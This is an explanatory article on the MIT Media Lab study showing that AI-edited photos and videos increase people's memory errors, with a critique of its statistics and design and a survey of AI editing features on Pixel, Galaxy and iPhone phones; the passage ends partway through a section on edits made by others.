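# What the MIT Media Lab false-memory findings mean for AI photo editing, testimony and records

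## What was reported in October 2026, and how memories change after the event

A false memory is a recollection of something that did not happen, or that happened differently. Since the 1970s psychologists have deliberately produced false memories, often by giving people wrong information about an event they had already witnessed. In October 2026 news outlets in several countries reported that AI-altered photographs have the same effect, based on an experiment from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) Media Lab. People who looked at a set of pictures and then saw it again with some of them changed by AI made more mistakes about the originals than people who saw the unaltered set twice.

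### Publication and press coverage

The experiment was two years old by then. *Synthetic Human Memories* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2024) first described it in September 2024, as a preprint (a paper released before peer review). The conference version (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) has the same title and is dated 25 April 2025. The team wrote it for CHI, a large conference on human-computer interaction, held in Yokohama that year. Three of the five authors, Pat Pataranutaporn, Samantha Chan and Pattie Maes, worked at the Media Lab, and Chayapatr Archiwaranguprok worked at the University of the Thai Chamber of Commerce in Bangkok. The fifth, Elizabeth Loftus of the University of California, Irvine, has studied false memory for about fifty years, and this experiment builds on her earlier ones.

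Journalists had been covering the finding since 2024. Within weeks of the preprint, Elgan (2024) predicted in *Synthetic human memories* that people would weaponize it. The Phoblographer (2025), a photography site, covered it in August 2025, and Longreads (2026) cited it in April 2026 in a feature on Sora, an OpenAI app that let people make deepfakes of themselves.

On 15 October 2026, The Washington Post ran a feature on AI and memory. *AI-Generated Content Can Plant Fake Memories, Researchers Say* (Yildirim, 2026), published on the technology site Gizmodo, reported that Maes had talked to the newspaper about her team's work. *Un experimento del MIT demuestra cómo la IA puede manipular* (Montoro, 2026) reported in Spanish that the result had surprised Maes, and that she told the Post she considered all of this basically very dangerous.

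Within four days, news outlets around the world had covered the study, mostly without giving its date. Yildirim and Montoro gave none. Leong (2026), in *MIT Study Finds AI Distorts Human Memories While Boosting Overconfidence*, called the study recent. The Ukrainian broadcaster 24 Канал, in *Штучний інтелект непомітно переписує людські спогади* (2026), introduced the research as new experiments. The Chinese outlet DoNews, in a news brief titled *研究证实AI篡改图像可植入虚假记忆* (2026), dated the experiment itself to October 2026. According to a notice at the foot of the brief, an AI model wrote it.

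The mistake affects how strong the October reports are as evidence. Someone who read five of them read about the same 200-participant experiment five times, so the reports don't count as five confirmations. The researchers also made their edits with tools from 2024: Adobe Photoshop's AI functions and Luma's Dream Machine, which turns a still picture into a short video. Their results don't show how much more or less a picture from a 2026 phone would mislead people.

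The Post also covered newer work, including a study from Georgetown University and the University of Washington in which misleading AI summaries of a video damaged people's memory of it. Neuroscience News reported on that study in *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026). Reporters sometimes mixed up the various studies. The MIT Media Lab itself presents the picture experiment on a project page with the group's other memory research, which includes a study of chatbots that question witnesses. In a Bloomberg column, *AI doesn't just lie — it can make you believe it*, Flam describes how participants in the chatbot study watched footage of an armed robbery and some of them then answered misleading questions about it. The Phoblographer had reported that they watched an AI-edited video of a crime, but the false detail came from the questions. The tripling of false memories reported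 by 24 Канал is also from the chatbot study, whereas the largest increase in the picture experiment was roughly a doubling.

### How later information gets into a memory

Loftus told Flam, whose column Deccan Herald also ran, that memory is "a constructive process" in which people put a memory together from pieces they acquired at different times. Her point was that people accept that pieces can go missing but have a much weaker sense that false ones can be added.

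Psychologists use the term post-event information for anything a person sees, hears or reads about an event after witnessing it, such as a friend's account, a news report, a detective's question or an edited photograph. The review *Recovered memories of trauma as a special (or not so special) form* names co-witnesses, relatives and police investigators as sources. It treats the police as a particularly sensitive case because investigators generally have their own information or assumptions about what happened.

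The philosophical paper *Epistemic innocence and the production of false memory beliefs* points out that even true post-event information can leave people mistaken about their own memory. They think they remember a detail from the event when they only learned it later. If the information is false, their account of the event also becomes less accurate. The misinformation effect is the rise in memory errors after a person meets false post-event information.

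The systematic review *Do cognitive abilities reduce eyewitness susceptibility to the misinformation effect?* describes the three stages in which researchers usually study this effect. Participants witness an event, are given misinformation about some of its details, and then try to recall the original event. The MIT team followed the same stages and showed participants AI-altered pictures in the second.

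In the classic demonstration, from 1974, Loftus and John Palmer showed people a film of a car accident and asked how fast the cars were going when they "hit", "smashed", "collided", "bumped" or "contacted", using a different verb for different people. The estimates of speed changed with the verb. Taken alone, this is weak evidence that memory changed, because a person with no clear idea of the speed might treat the verb as a hint and adjust the guess, while remembering the film just as before.

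Loftus and Palmer ran a second experiment, which Simply Psychology's *Loftus and Palmer (1974)* describes. Fifty participants got the speed question with "hit", fifty got it with "smashed", and fifty got no speed question. A week later, without seeing the film again, everyone answered ten questions, including one about broken glass. The film showed no broken glass, but participants who had read "smashed" were more likely to report seeing it.

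Nobody had told the participants about any glass. They remembered a crash, a word made it seem more violent, and some of them apparently filled in what a violent crash would leave on the road. An altered photograph requires no such inference, because it shows the viewer a wrong detail or removes a right one.

To distinguish an event from a later picture of it, a person has to judge where a remembered detail came from, which psychologists call source monitoring. One question in the MIT test was whether the bride in a wedding picture had been smiling in the original. Someone who has seen the bride with two expressions may recall one vividly and still have to work out which picture it belongs to. Vividness is a poor guide because the person really did see both expressions. The review *Cognitive and neural mechanisms underlying false memories* describes the resulting error as misattribution,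 in which a person ties a memory to the wrong moment, place or subject.

AI edits make this judgment hard. An AI edit here means a change made by AI to part of a real picture. Because the rest of the picture stays the same, the viewer has few clues for telling the edited version from the original. Pataranutaporn and colleagues distinguish AI edits from deepfakes, which are realistic AI-made pictures, videos or recordings that show people doing or saying things they did not. They suggest that people may be wary of outright fakes but less alert to slight changes in scenes from their own lives. That is plausible, but their experiment did not include deepfakes, so it didn't test this idea. Pataranutaporn gave Flam a simpler reason for concern: "People don't usually question their own memory."

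Researchers still disagree about what happens to the original detail. The later information may overwrite it, blend with it, or only come to mind more easily because it is more recent. If the original detail survives, a good cue might bring it back, but if it is gone, the person can recover it only from an outside source, such as an unaltered copy of the picture.

In legal settings, the usual term for a change in a witness's memory or account caused by post-event information is contamination. An account can change even when the memory does not. For example, a witness might read a colleague's report and adjust a statement to agree with it while privately remembering something else. Another witness might read the same report, come to sincerely recall its version, and defend it in good faith. Their written statements could be identical, even though only the second witness's memory has changed.

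### Wrong details, invented events and mere beliefs

The October headlines conflated several kinds of memory error that psychologists distinguish. In the mildest kind, a person remembers a real event but gets a detail wrong. For example, a guest at a wedding under a grey sky might look through a friend's brightened pictures and later remember sunshine. The MIT experiment measured this kind of error, but its participants had only seen photographs of other people's weddings, streets and races.

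Researchers can also lead people to remember an entire event that never took place, but this takes more work. In the "lost in the mall" study, participants thought and wrote about four childhood events. Family members had supplied three of them, and the researchers had invented the fourth, in which the participant got lost in a shopping mall. Six of 24 people came to remember the invented event, according to *Epistemic innocence and the production of false memory beliefs*. Pataranutaporn and colleagues cite a larger replication in which 35% did. They also cite a study in which half the participants developed complete or partial false memories from a fake childhood photograph, after three interviews in which they were guided to picture the scene. They note that earlier studies like these needed people to edit the pictures, build trust and lead the sessions, and they worry that AI could take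 over much of this labour. Their own experiment did not test that possibility, since nobody interviewed the participants about their childhoods or tried to persuade them that they had been somewhere they hadn't.

People can also believe something false about the past without remembering it. A woman may be certain that she had chickenpox as a toddler because her mother has always said so, even though she doesn't remember it. If her mother has confused her with her brother, the woman has a false belief but no false memory. One of the studies in 24 Канал's report seems to be about this kind of belief, at least as the broadcaster described it. Almost half the participants believed in film remakes that were never made, including a version of *The Matrix* with Will Smith, and they could have believed that these films existed without remembering watching them.

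*Legal Evidence–Authority Dissociation in juror judgment*, a 2026 paper on jurors and AI advice, raises the possibility that a juror misremembers where a detail came from but doesn't use it to form the belief behind the verdict. A contaminated memory and a wrong decision can each occur without the other.

Much of the coverage shifted from describing the first of these errors to describing the second. Loupia (2026) has the headline *L'IA vous fait croire à des événements qui n'ont jamais existé* ("AI makes you believe in events that never existed"), but the summary below it refers, more accurately, to invented details. Leong wrote that AI was convincing people to remember events that never took place. Yildirim stayed closer to the experiment, saying that participants were more likely to misremember the original image.

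People who are prone to one kind of memory error are not equally prone to the others. *Do cognitive abilities reduce eyewitness susceptibility to the misinformation effect?* reports that memories of wholly fabricated events are only very weakly correlated with errors from misinformation about details, and that researchers suspect a separate mechanism behind each. So although the finding of twice as many mistakes about the contents of photographs is real, it gives little reason to expect that the same photographs could make anyone remember a ferry trip that never happened.

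Some of the confusion starts with the study's own vocabulary. Pataranutaporn and colleagues define false memories as recollections of events that never occurred or that depart significantly from reality, which covers both the ferry and the sunshine. Their scoring was broader still. They counted any wrong answer about an original picture as a false memory and put only "unsure" answers in a separate category. A participant who had forgotten the bride's expression and guessed wrong therefore counted the same as one who vividly remembered the wrong expression. Participants also rated their confidence in each answer, which helps distinguish guesses from firm beliefs, but the count of false memories doesn't take those ratings into account.

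## The experiment: what was tested and what it found

By this count, every group in the MIT experiment had false memories, including the group that never saw an altered picture. The effect of AI editing is therefore the difference between the groups, which depends on what each group looked at.

Pataranutaporn and colleagues describe the procedure and results in detail in their 2024 preprint. The abstract of the CHI version gives the same 200 participants in four groups of 50 and the same two main ratios, 2.05 for the number of false memories and 1.19 for confidence in them. The group averages and statistical tests come from the preprint, which contains several misprints.

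### Procedure

The team recruited adults living in the United States through CloudResearch, a service that finds participants for online studies. Participants were 20 to 73 years old, with an average age of 38, and included equal numbers of women and men. The researchers registered their plan beforehand, which makes it harder to choose a flattering analysis after seeing the results. To disguise the memory test, they told participants that they would see some images, then "filtered" versions of the same images, and then give feedback on the filter. The consent form disclosed that the study might involve deception.

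Everyone first viewed the same 24 unedited pictures, which included politicians shaking hands, views from a trip and a portrait of a NASA astronaut. They had two minutes for the set, about five seconds a picture, and could flip through it as they would on Instagram. Then they played Pac-Man for two minutes.

After the game, participants saw a second set, labeled "AI-enhanced image". The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four versions. The control group saw the unedited pictures again. A second group saw the set with 12 of the 24 pictures edited. A third saw five-second AI videos made from the unedited pictures, and a fourth saw AI videos made from the edited set. Because every group saw the label, including the control group, the experiment cannot show whether a label protects memory.

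The edits changed people, objects or surroundings. The researchers altered a woman's expression, a runner's ethnicity and the gender of one person in a group. They added a military vehicle to one scene and a stop sign to another, and removed military uniforms from a third. They removed the signs of melting ice from a landscape, changed the time of day in one picture and replaced the background of another. Some of these edits are subtle, as the preprint describes them, but adding a military vehicle changes what a picture is about, and few people would expect a photo-enhancement tool to do that.

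The memory test had 24 questions, one for each picture. Each question appeared beside its picture, with the important detail masked so that people could recognize the picture without seeing the answer. A participant might have to agree or disagree that the original had shown a military presence, or answer "unsure", and then rate their confidence from 1 (extremely lacking) to 7 (extremely confident). Some questions were about things the edits had added and others about things they had removed, so a person who agreed with everything would not have looked especially misled.

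### Wrong answers in each group

The main result covers only the 12 pictures that had an edited version. All four groups answered the same 12 questions, so the control group's score shows how often people get these details wrong when nobody has misled them. The table gives the averages per person that Pataranutaporn and colleagues report, except for the "unsure" answers, which are calculated by subtracting the other answers from the total.

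| What the group saw second | Wrong, out of 12 | Unsure | Right | Share wrong | Confidence in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited pictures (control) | 2.27 | 1.80 | 7.94 | 18.9% | 4.54 |
| Videos of unedited pictures | 2.84 | 2.18 | 6.98 | 23.7% | 4.38 |
| Edited stills | 3.77 | 1.76 | 6.47 | 31.4% | 5.03 |
| Videos of edited pictures | 4.64 | 2.10 | 5.26 | 38.7% | 5.41 |

The abstract's "2.05 times" is 4.64 divided by 2.27. A typical person who saw videos of edited pictures got between four and five of the 12 questions wrong, compared with two or three in the control group. The difference is about 2.4 questions, with a rough 95% range of 1.6 to 3.2 given how widely individual scores varied. The ratio compares numbers of wrong answers, so it doesn't mean that twice as many people formed a false memory. Even the worst-affected group gave more right answers than wrong ones.

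People who saw edited stills, which are closer to what most people have in a photo library, gave an average of 1.5 more wrong answers than the control group, a rise of about two thirds. Chance is a poor explanation for either increase. If the edits had no effect, a difference as large as the one for stills would appear in about one in 4,000 such experiments, and one as large as the difference for videos of edited pictures would be far rarer.

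Videos of unedited pictures did not significantly raise errors. Participants who saw them made 0.6 more mistakes than the control group, with a 95% range from 0.2 fewer to 1.3 more. Video alone could still have a small effect, but the experiment was too small to establish one.

The evidence that video makes an edit more misleading is also less clear than the coverage suggests. The group that saw edited pictures as videos made 0.9 more mistakes than the group that saw them as stills, but the preprint lists no significant difference between the two in false memories, only in right answers. Editing alone added 1.5 wrong answers and video alone added 0.6, a total of 2.1, while the two combined added 2.4. Because the combined effect was only slightly larger than the sum of the separate effects, the preprint's statement that moving pictures "significantly amplify" the distortion needs qualification.

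The team also combined accuracy and confidence in one score. A right answer added its confidence rating, a wrong answer subtracted it, and an "unsure" answer counted as zero. Someone who got all 12 details right with full confidence would score 84. The control group averaged 32, the group shown edited stills averaged 16, and the group shown videos of edited pictures averaged 3, which means their wrong answers, weighted by confidence, almost cancelled out their right ones.

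The groups scored about the same on the 12 unedited pictures. If one group had happened to include more people with poor memory, it should have done worse on those pictures too. The similar scores and the random assignment are good evidence that what people saw in the second set caused the additional errors.

None of the misprints threatens this main result. The preprint gives one probability as 8.246, but a probability cannot exceed 1, and 0.8246 would fit the rest of the line. The averages also fit groups of 49, 50, 51 and 50 people better than four groups of 50. The researchers made a more substantive mistake with the combined score. They took a low value on a test of normality to mean that their data followed a bell curve, when a low value is evidence against it. With groups of this size and differences this large, the error probably changes little.

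### Kinds of edit and kinds of people

Edits to people produced the most wrong answers. The control group was wrong about those pictures 19% of the time, the group shown edited stills 42% and the group shown videos of edited pictures 45%. The figures were 16%, 21% and 37% for edits to objects, and 10%, 25% and 33% for edits to surroundings.

Pataranutaporn and colleagues emphasise surroundings, where they find the most dramatic increase in errors. They put it at 2.2 times the control group's rate, but their own averages give 3.5 times. That ratio is high mainly because the control group made few mistakes about surroundings. In percentage points, edits to people raised errors the most (by 26), followed by surroundings (24) and objects (21). These numbers don't support the suggestion in the preprint's discussion that details of people resist further distortion by AI.

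The ranking is weak evidence. The averages are consistent with three pictures of each type, which would leave three of the 12 edited pictures out of the comparison, and one forgettable face could change a three-picture average a lot. The researchers call this analysis exploratory and report no significance tests for it. Another comparison divides the pictures into daily life, news and documentary, with four in each category. In all three categories, errors were higher in the group shown videos of edited pictures than in the control group, so the effect does not seem to depend on one kind of subject.

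Older participants had slightly fewer false memories. The coefficient for age was −0.031 per year, so, other things being equal, a person ten years older gave about 0.3 fewer wrong answers out of 12, with a plausible range of 0.1 to 0.6 fewer. The researchers rightly call the effect small, but between a 25-year-old and a 65-year-old it would come to about 1.2 answers, not much less than the effect of the edited stills.

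Younger participants made more errors, which the researchers interpret as greater susceptibility to AI-altered media, perhaps because younger people are more used to it. But the age coefficient shows only how the number of errors varied with age. The published model has no term for whether edits affected younger people more than older people, and younger participants may just have paid less attention throughout. Gender, education, familiarity with AI filters, self-rated memory and scepticism towards the media showed no significant relationship with the number of errors. With a sample of 200, that rules out only fairly strong relationships.

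### Confidence

People who saw videos of edited pictures were significantly more confident in their wrong answers than the control group, with average ratings of 5.41 and 4.54. People who saw edited stills averaged 5.03, but the preprint does not report that increase over the control group as significant. People who saw videos of unedited pictures were, if anything, a little less confident in their mistakes than the control group. These data support a narrower claim than those of Leong, who put "Boosting Overconfidence" in the headline, and Yildirim, who wrote that people who viewed the altered images were overly confident in their false recollections.

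The newspapers' broader claim has a basis in the paper's discussion section. There, Pataranutaporn and colleagues write of "alarming confidence" and attribute misplaced certainty to edited images in general. Only afterwards do they add that the effect was greatest for videos.

Even for videos, the evidence on confidence is weaker than the evidence on errors. The overall test gave a p-value of 0.0354, which the preprint misprints as greater than 0.05. The methods section specifies a strict correction for multiple comparisons (Bonferroni), but the results use a more lenient one (Benjamini–Hochberg). The difference in false memories is large enough that the choice hardly matters, but the difference in confidence might not be statistically significant under the stricter correction. Each person's average confidence is also based on very few answers, because people in the control group made only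 about two mistakes each.

People in the edited groups may also have been surer of their wrong answers because many of those answers matched something they had seen a few minutes earlier. In the control group, a wrong answer was often a guess about a detail the person had barely noticed. The higher average confidence in the edited groups may therefore reflect a smaller share of hesitant guesses among the errors, rather than AI making people more certain of mistakes they would have made anyway. The edits did not make people more confident in general, since confidence in correct answers did not differ significantly between groups.

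### From wrong answers to implanted memories

The paper's title states that AI-edited images and videos "can implant false memories". If every wrong answer is a false memory, people in the control group had more than two each, although nobody had tried to implant any. The edits can account for, at most, the wrong answers beyond the control group's number. Those make up about half of the wrong answers in the group that saw videos of edited pictures and two fifths in the group that saw edited stills.

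The scoring of false memories has been disputed before. Tombs, in *False Memories Are Harder to Create Than Once Thought*, describes a reanalysis by Chris Brewin and colleagues of an Irish replication of the "lost in the mall" study. The replication's investigators judged that many more participants had false memories than reported having them. On average, the participants judged to have false memories explicitly recalled fewer than two of the six core details of the invented story. Of those judged to have a full false memory, 20% did not recall being lost, and neither did 58% of those judged to have a partial one. The MIT team avoided such judgments by asking about single details, but its participants never had to describe the bride or explain how the memory felt.

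The comparison with the control group has a further weakness. The control group saw the true details twice, whereas the two groups that received edited stills or videos of edited pictures saw the original version of each edited picture only once. Some of the gap must come from this extra exposure. *Distress reactions and susceptibility to misinformation for an analogue trauma event* gives an idea of how much repetition can matter, because it compared neutral details with details that later information had either misstated or repeated correctly. On a recall test, the odds of a right answer were 2.35 times as high for neutral details as for misstated ones, and 4.06 times as high for correctly repeated ones. Correct repetition thus improved the odds by a factor of about 1.7 relative to neutral details.

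The MIT control group resembles the people with the correct reminder. The experiment had no neutral group that saw the originals once and then looked at unrelated pictures. The figure of 2.05 therefore compares a misleading second look with a helpful one, and probably overstates how much harm the misleading look did on its own.

### Changed memories or changed answers

Whether misinformation damages the original memory is a harder question, and it predates AI. In the 1970s and early 1980s, most researchers took the misinformation effect as evidence that later information damages the memory of the event, or at least makes it inaccessible. Loftus and Hoffman (1989) recall that this idea bothered people because it contradicted the textbook view that stored memories are permanent and forgetting is a failure to retrieve them. In 1985, Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza argued that the standard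 experiments had not shown any damage.

Their argument was about how psychologists tested memory. In a typical experiment, people saw slides of a man with a hammer. Some later read about a screwdriver, while others read only about a "tool". Everyone then chose between a hammer and a screwdriver. The misled people chose the screwdriver more often, which suggested that their memory had changed. But some people in both groups never noticed the hammer. In the neutral group, they would guess, and about half would guess right. In the misled group, they would remember reading about a screwdriver and pick that. Other misled people might remember both tools but assume that the experimenter knew better. The misled group would then score worse even if nobody's memory of the hammer had changed.

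McCloskey and Zaragoza removed the suggested item, the screwdriver, from the test and offered a choice between the hammer and something new, such as a wrench. People who had never noticed the hammer now had to guess, whether or not they had been misled. If the suggestion had damaged the memories of those who had noticed the hammer, the misled group should still have done worse. It did just as well as the other group, and McCloskey and Zaragoza concluded that the original memories were intact.

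The MIT questions are open to the same objection, because they were directly about the detail that the edit had added or removed. A rough calculation shows how much of the result guessing could explain. The control group gave 66% right answers and 19% wrong ones. Suppose all the wrong answers were guesses, and people guess right as often as wrong. Then another 19% of the answers were lucky guesses, and people truly remembered the detail about 47% of the time. Now suppose the edited pictures leave those memories intact but make every guess match the altered version. People would then be wrong 38% of the time and right 47% of the time. The group that saw videos of edited pictures was wrong 38.7% of the time and right 43.8%.

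So almost the entire effect could have arisen without a change to anyone's memory of an original. That may not be what happened, because people may not guess evenly and some of the control group's mistakes may have been sincere recollections. The averages alone aren't enough to tell which of the two explanations is right.

The confidence ratings also don't show whether participants had false memories of the original images. They rated their confidence in their wrong answers at 5.41 out of 7 on average, so evidently they weren't all just guessing. But they knew they were looking at filtered versions, and filters usually change the colours or the light. Nobody told them that objects had been added or removed. Someone who remembered a military vehicle from the second set therefore had good reason to think it had been in the first set too, and could be confident in that wrong answer without having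 a false memory of the original.

Loftus, who later co-authored the MIT paper, replied to McCloskey and Zaragoza the same year in *The Fate of Memory* (Loftus, Schooler and Wagenaar, 1985). She and her colleagues objected that a choice between two items is an insensitive test because so many people get it right by luck. They described an honours thesis by William Benzing, who repeated the modified procedure but had people divide points among four items by how likely each seemed. Someone sure of the hammer might give it 70 points and the other tools 10 each, while someone with no idea would give each 25. On this more sensitive test, misled people did worse even when the suggested item was not among the options.

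The effect was much smaller than on the traditional test, though. Most importantly for the MIT result, Loftus and colleagues conceded that a substantial part of the misinformation effect under the usual procedure may come from people who never took in the original detail and are biased towards the suggested one. They maintained that bias does not explain all of it. In an earlier experiment designed to identify people who were only going along with the experimenter, Loftus and two co-authors could clearly place just 12% of the misled participants in that category.

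Loftus and colleagues also pointed to answers that blended the two versions of an event. People saw a green car drive past an accident and later read that it was blue. Asked to pick the car's colour from a wheel of 30 shades, they tended to choose blue or a bluish green. If their memory of green were unchanged and they were only choosing which version to believe, more of them should have picked plain green or plain blue. McCloskey and Zaragoza could reply that people remembered both colours and deliberately chose one in between. Loftus and colleagues doubted this because people were so sure of their blended colours, but they admitted that blends do not quite prove that the original memory has changed.

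A similar test would work for some of the MIT edits. For the picture with the altered time of day, participants could have adjusted a slider until the light matched what they remembered, and a setting between the two versions would have suggested a blended memory. For the woman's expression, they could have chosen between the original and a third expression that appeared in neither version. An added vehicle is harder to test this way because the original picture had no such vehicle, so there is no obvious third option.

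Tversky and Tuchin (1989), in *A Reconciliation of the Evidence on Eyewitness Testimony*, changed the test again and had people answer "yes" or "no" instead of choosing between two items. This lets a person accept both the hammer and the screwdriver, or neither. The MIT study used similar answers, "agree" and "disagree", but had only one question for each picture, so a participant who agreed that the bride had been smiling could not show that they also remembered a straight face.

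*Self-delivered misinformation*, a later paper on people who unknowingly receive altered versions of their own answers, still lists response bias as a possible explanation that is hard to rule out. The remedy it describes is to warn people about the misinformation before the final test. A participant who then answers correctly must still have had access to the original detail, while one who repeats the error is less likely to be merely following the later source. The MIT team could have given half of each group such a warning after the second set of pictures. Without it, their experiment shows that altered pictures change what people report about the originals, but not how often the memory itself changed.

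### Timing, other people's pictures and the part AI played

Participants took the test right after viewing the second set, only minutes after first seeing the originals. Errors might fade within a day or become more common as people forget which version they saw first. In its study of chatbots that question witnesses, the MIT Media Lab group tested people again after a week and found as many false memories as before. This makes it plausible that false memories from pictures persist too, but a series of leading questions about a robbery influences people differently from another look at a photograph.

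Pataranutaporn and colleagues acknowledge that the exposure was brief and expect repeated viewing to strengthen the effect, as earlier research on suggestion indicates. Repetition could also weaken it, since someone who keeps returning to a picture has more chances to notice something wrong with it.

The pictures also showed strangers. A participant who misremembered the bride's expression had seen her for about five seconds and had no other memory of the wedding. A guest would remember the speeches, the weather and the drive home, any of which might contradict an altered photograph. But people look at their own pictures far more often, and may have forgotten most of the day by the time they do. The experiment can't show which of these matters more. The same uncertainty applies to the paper's remarks on trauma therapy and wrongful convictions, since patients and witnesses remember events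 they were present for.

The researchers describe their study as one of the first on how generative AI editing affects memory, and they believed it was the first on manipulated video. The second claim is doubtful because Popular Science's *Deepfake videos may be convincing enough to create false memories* describes earlier work at University College Cork, in which nearly 440 people watched deepfaked film clips.

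No group saw edits made by hand, so the experiment cannot show that AI edits mislead people more than traditional retouching does. The researchers decided what to change in each picture and used Photoshop's AI functions to make the changes, as a skilled retoucher could have done with older tools. There is little reason to expect two equally convincing pictures to differ in their effect, since a viewer sees the same stop sign however the edit was made. AI does make such edits faster and cheaper, and it lets untrained people produce them. However, both groups that saw edited material received the same 12 finished edits, so the results do not show how many more altered pictures people will now encounter.

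## Photo editing on phones

Pataranutaporn and colleagues made their 12 edits in Photoshop, but they were interested in phone editing and pointed to tools in Apple Photos, Google Photos and Samsung's Galaxy AI that let people remove or alter parts of a photo in a few steps. All three companies have since released tools that make bigger changes with less effort. Whether the experiment's results apply to these tools depends mostly on who chose the change and whether the person who later looks at the photo knows about it.

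### What counts as an AI edit

Phone software processes every photo before the owner opens an editing app. Google's Pixel phones, for example, can magnify a scene up to 30 times by combining a burst of shots, using the natural movement of the owner's hand to gather extra detail, according to Google's *How Pixel’s AI Zoom Delivers Clear Photos From Far Away*. The result is sharper than any single shot but still shows what was in front of the lens, whereas an AI edit changes what the picture shows. A rough test for such a change is whether it could lead a viewer to give a wrong answer about the scene. Sharpening a blurred face rarely causes such a mistake, but opening the person's closed eyes can.

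Pataranutaporn and colleagues describe deepfakes as typically complete fabrications, often malicious, but some phone tools fall between a deepfake and an edit. A Google Photos user can ask the software to open a friend's eyes or add a smile, and Google says it does this using other pictures of that friend in the user's library. Like a deepfake, the result shows a person doing something they did not do, but everything else in the picture is accurate. The accurate part probably matters more for memory, because someone who was there recognises the room and the clothes and has no particular reason to doubt the smile.

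| Change | Who chooses it | Who knows about it |
|---|---|---|
| The camera software alters the picture as it takes it | The software, under settings the owner may have forgotten | Possibly nobody |
| The owner edits the picture afterwards | The owner | The owner, at least at first |
| Someone else edits the picture before sharing it | That person | Usually only that person |
| Someone turns a still into a video | That person picks the effect, and the software invents the movement | That person, and anyone who knows there was only a still |

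### Changes made as the camera takes the picture

Google's Auto Best Take, on Pixel 10 and Pixel 11 phones, can merge faces from several shots of a group into one photo. According to Thompson (2025), in *5 features for taking perfect group photos with Pixel 10*, the software analyses up to 150 frames to find one in which everyone looks right, and builds a composite if there isn't one. The owner first has to turn on two camera settings, as Google's *Get a great photo every time with Top Shot* explains, but doesn't have to approve each merge after that. Each person in the composite made the expression shown at some point during the burst, but the group may never have looked that way at any one moment.

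Google's *Pixel Best Take Lets Everyone Look Their Best in Photos on Pixel* includes a wedding among its examples. If the bride blinks while the groom smiles, both will be "beaming in the final image". The MIT researchers asked participants whether a bride had been smiling, so Google is advertising much the same kind of change that the researchers treated as misinformation.

Automatic merges may not happen often. Android Authority's *I've had the Pixel 10 for 10 months, and I'm still confused* reports that its reviewer took more than 4,000 photos and videos without being sure of having seen one, and none of the reviewer's colleagues had seen one either. A few times, an extra picture appeared that the reviewer did not remember taking. It might have been a merge, but nothing in the app identified it as one, so even a professional looking for the feature could not tell whether it had worked.

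Some zoom pictures contain detail that the camera never recorded. *The Pixel 11 series* (Boone and Rathi, 2026) announced a zoom of up to 120 times for Google's newest Pro phones. Google says that beyond 30 times, the software takes several frames and uses generative AI to rebuild the image with new pixels. PetaPixel's *Google Pixel 11 Pro Review* (2026) notes that it does this for animals and objects but not for people. This rules out one obvious danger, that the software would invent a distant stranger's face.

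Many owners apparently did not know about the invented detail. After a partial lunar eclipse in August 2026, some posted crisp pictures of the moon as proof of how good the camera was, and other forum users mocked them for days, Droid Life reported. Forum posts can't show how common the misunderstanding was. It also differs from the problem in the MIT experiment, because people can't see the fine detail of the moon's surface with the naked eye and so have no memory of it for the photo to change. At worst, they come to believe something false about the moon or about how well they saw it.

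Another new Pixel feature, Magic Capture, mostly selects pictures. The owner starts a session, and the software analyses almost 400 frames and keeps the best moments, such as a laugh or a great smile, according to Google's *Stay present while taking pictures with Magic Capture on Pixel 11* (2026). It also crops, straightens and unblurs pictures if the owner opts in, although Google's store describes these edits as automatic. None of this puts a false detail in a picture, but it could still leave a record of a birthday party that shows only laughing children. Parents have always been able to do the same by throwing away pictures of children crying.

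The MIT participants saw an accurate picture and then an altered one. When a phone alters a picture as it takes it, the owner may never see an accurate version and can compare the picture only with the scene they witnessed. Having been there could protect their memory, because they also heard the conversation and saw what happened before and after. But they may not have noticed a blink that lasted a fraction of a second. No group in the experiment witnessed a real scene, so its error rates can't be used to predict how often merged faces would distort memory.

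### Edits the owner asks for

All three companies let people erase things from a photo. In Google Photos, users can open Magic Eraser and tap a suggested object, or circle or brush over something else, according to Google's *Edit a photo or video on your Pixel phone or tablet*. Samsung's *Photo Assist*, a guide for Galaxy S26 owners, describes an eraser with a "Suggest erases" button that appears when the software finds objects it could remove.

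Apple's version is called Clean Up. Apple (2026) announced in June that iOS 27, its autumn software update for iPhones, would make the tool better at filling in complex scenes. It now advertises that Clean Up can remove "even larger objects". The upgraded tool has a quick mode and a slower high-quality mode, which Engadget's *How to use the AI Clean Up tool in iOS 27* recommends for removing a crowd behind a selfie. Clean Up often tries to detect what the user wants to remove, but Engadget found that circling the object was more accurate.

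Erasing a person from a photo removes a true detail and adds an invented one. The camera usually has no record of what was behind the person, so the software fills the gap with something that matches the surroundings, such as an empty stretch of bench.

Owners can also add things to a photo. On a Galaxy phone, they can mark an empty area and type what should go there, replace one object with another, or move and resize a person. The newest version of Samsung's software also accepts spoken requests, according to Samsung's *One UI*. Google Photos takes typed or spoken requests. Google's *10 things to know about the camera on Pixel 10* gives the example of asking it to remove the glare, brighten the photo and add clouds to the sky. Anyone who later relied on the edited photo to recall the weather would get it wrong.

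Two other Apple tools add generated scenery to photos. Extend adds to the edges of a photo, for instance to straighten a crooked horizon without cropping anything out. Spatial Reframing shifts the viewpoint as if the photographer had stood somewhere else, and generates new content only where the shift requires it. Apple presents its editing tools as "respecting the original moment as it was captured". The new content may well be consistent with the photo, but the software has no information about what was outside the frame, so if a second child was standing just to the left, Extend could fill her place with grass.

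The MIT experiment did not test whether people's own edits mislead them. Pataranutaporn and colleagues only hypothesise that people may eventually forget they edited a picture, and that it would then affect them much as a picture edited by someone else would. They recommend a follow-up study on whether it matters who does the editing.

Making an edit yourself may well protect you against a false memory. To erase a man from a photo, the owner usually has to look at him, select him and check the result, and each step is a chance to remember both the man and the edit. An owner who remembers the edit will know not to trust that part of the picture later. But accepting a suggested removal takes only a tap or two, and someone who tidies up 40 holiday photos in an evening may not remember any particular one. *Self-delivered misinformation* doesn't settle whether making the edit yourself helps, because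 the people in that research did not know that anyone had altered their answers.

A direct test would have people photograph a real event. Half of them would then remove a chosen detail, and the other half would receive the same pictures with the detail already gone. Weeks later, the researchers would ask everyone about the detail and, separately, whether anyone had edited the picture. If those who made the edits gave as many wrong answers as the others and no longer remembered editing, the hypothesis would have good support.

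### Edits made by someone else

Pataranutaporn and colleagues designed their experiment to resemble cases in which someone else has altered the picture, such as anonymous edits on social media and news sites, automatic filters, and changes that friends or relatives make to a personal photo without fully explaining them. Nobody told the participants what had changed in the pictures they saw.

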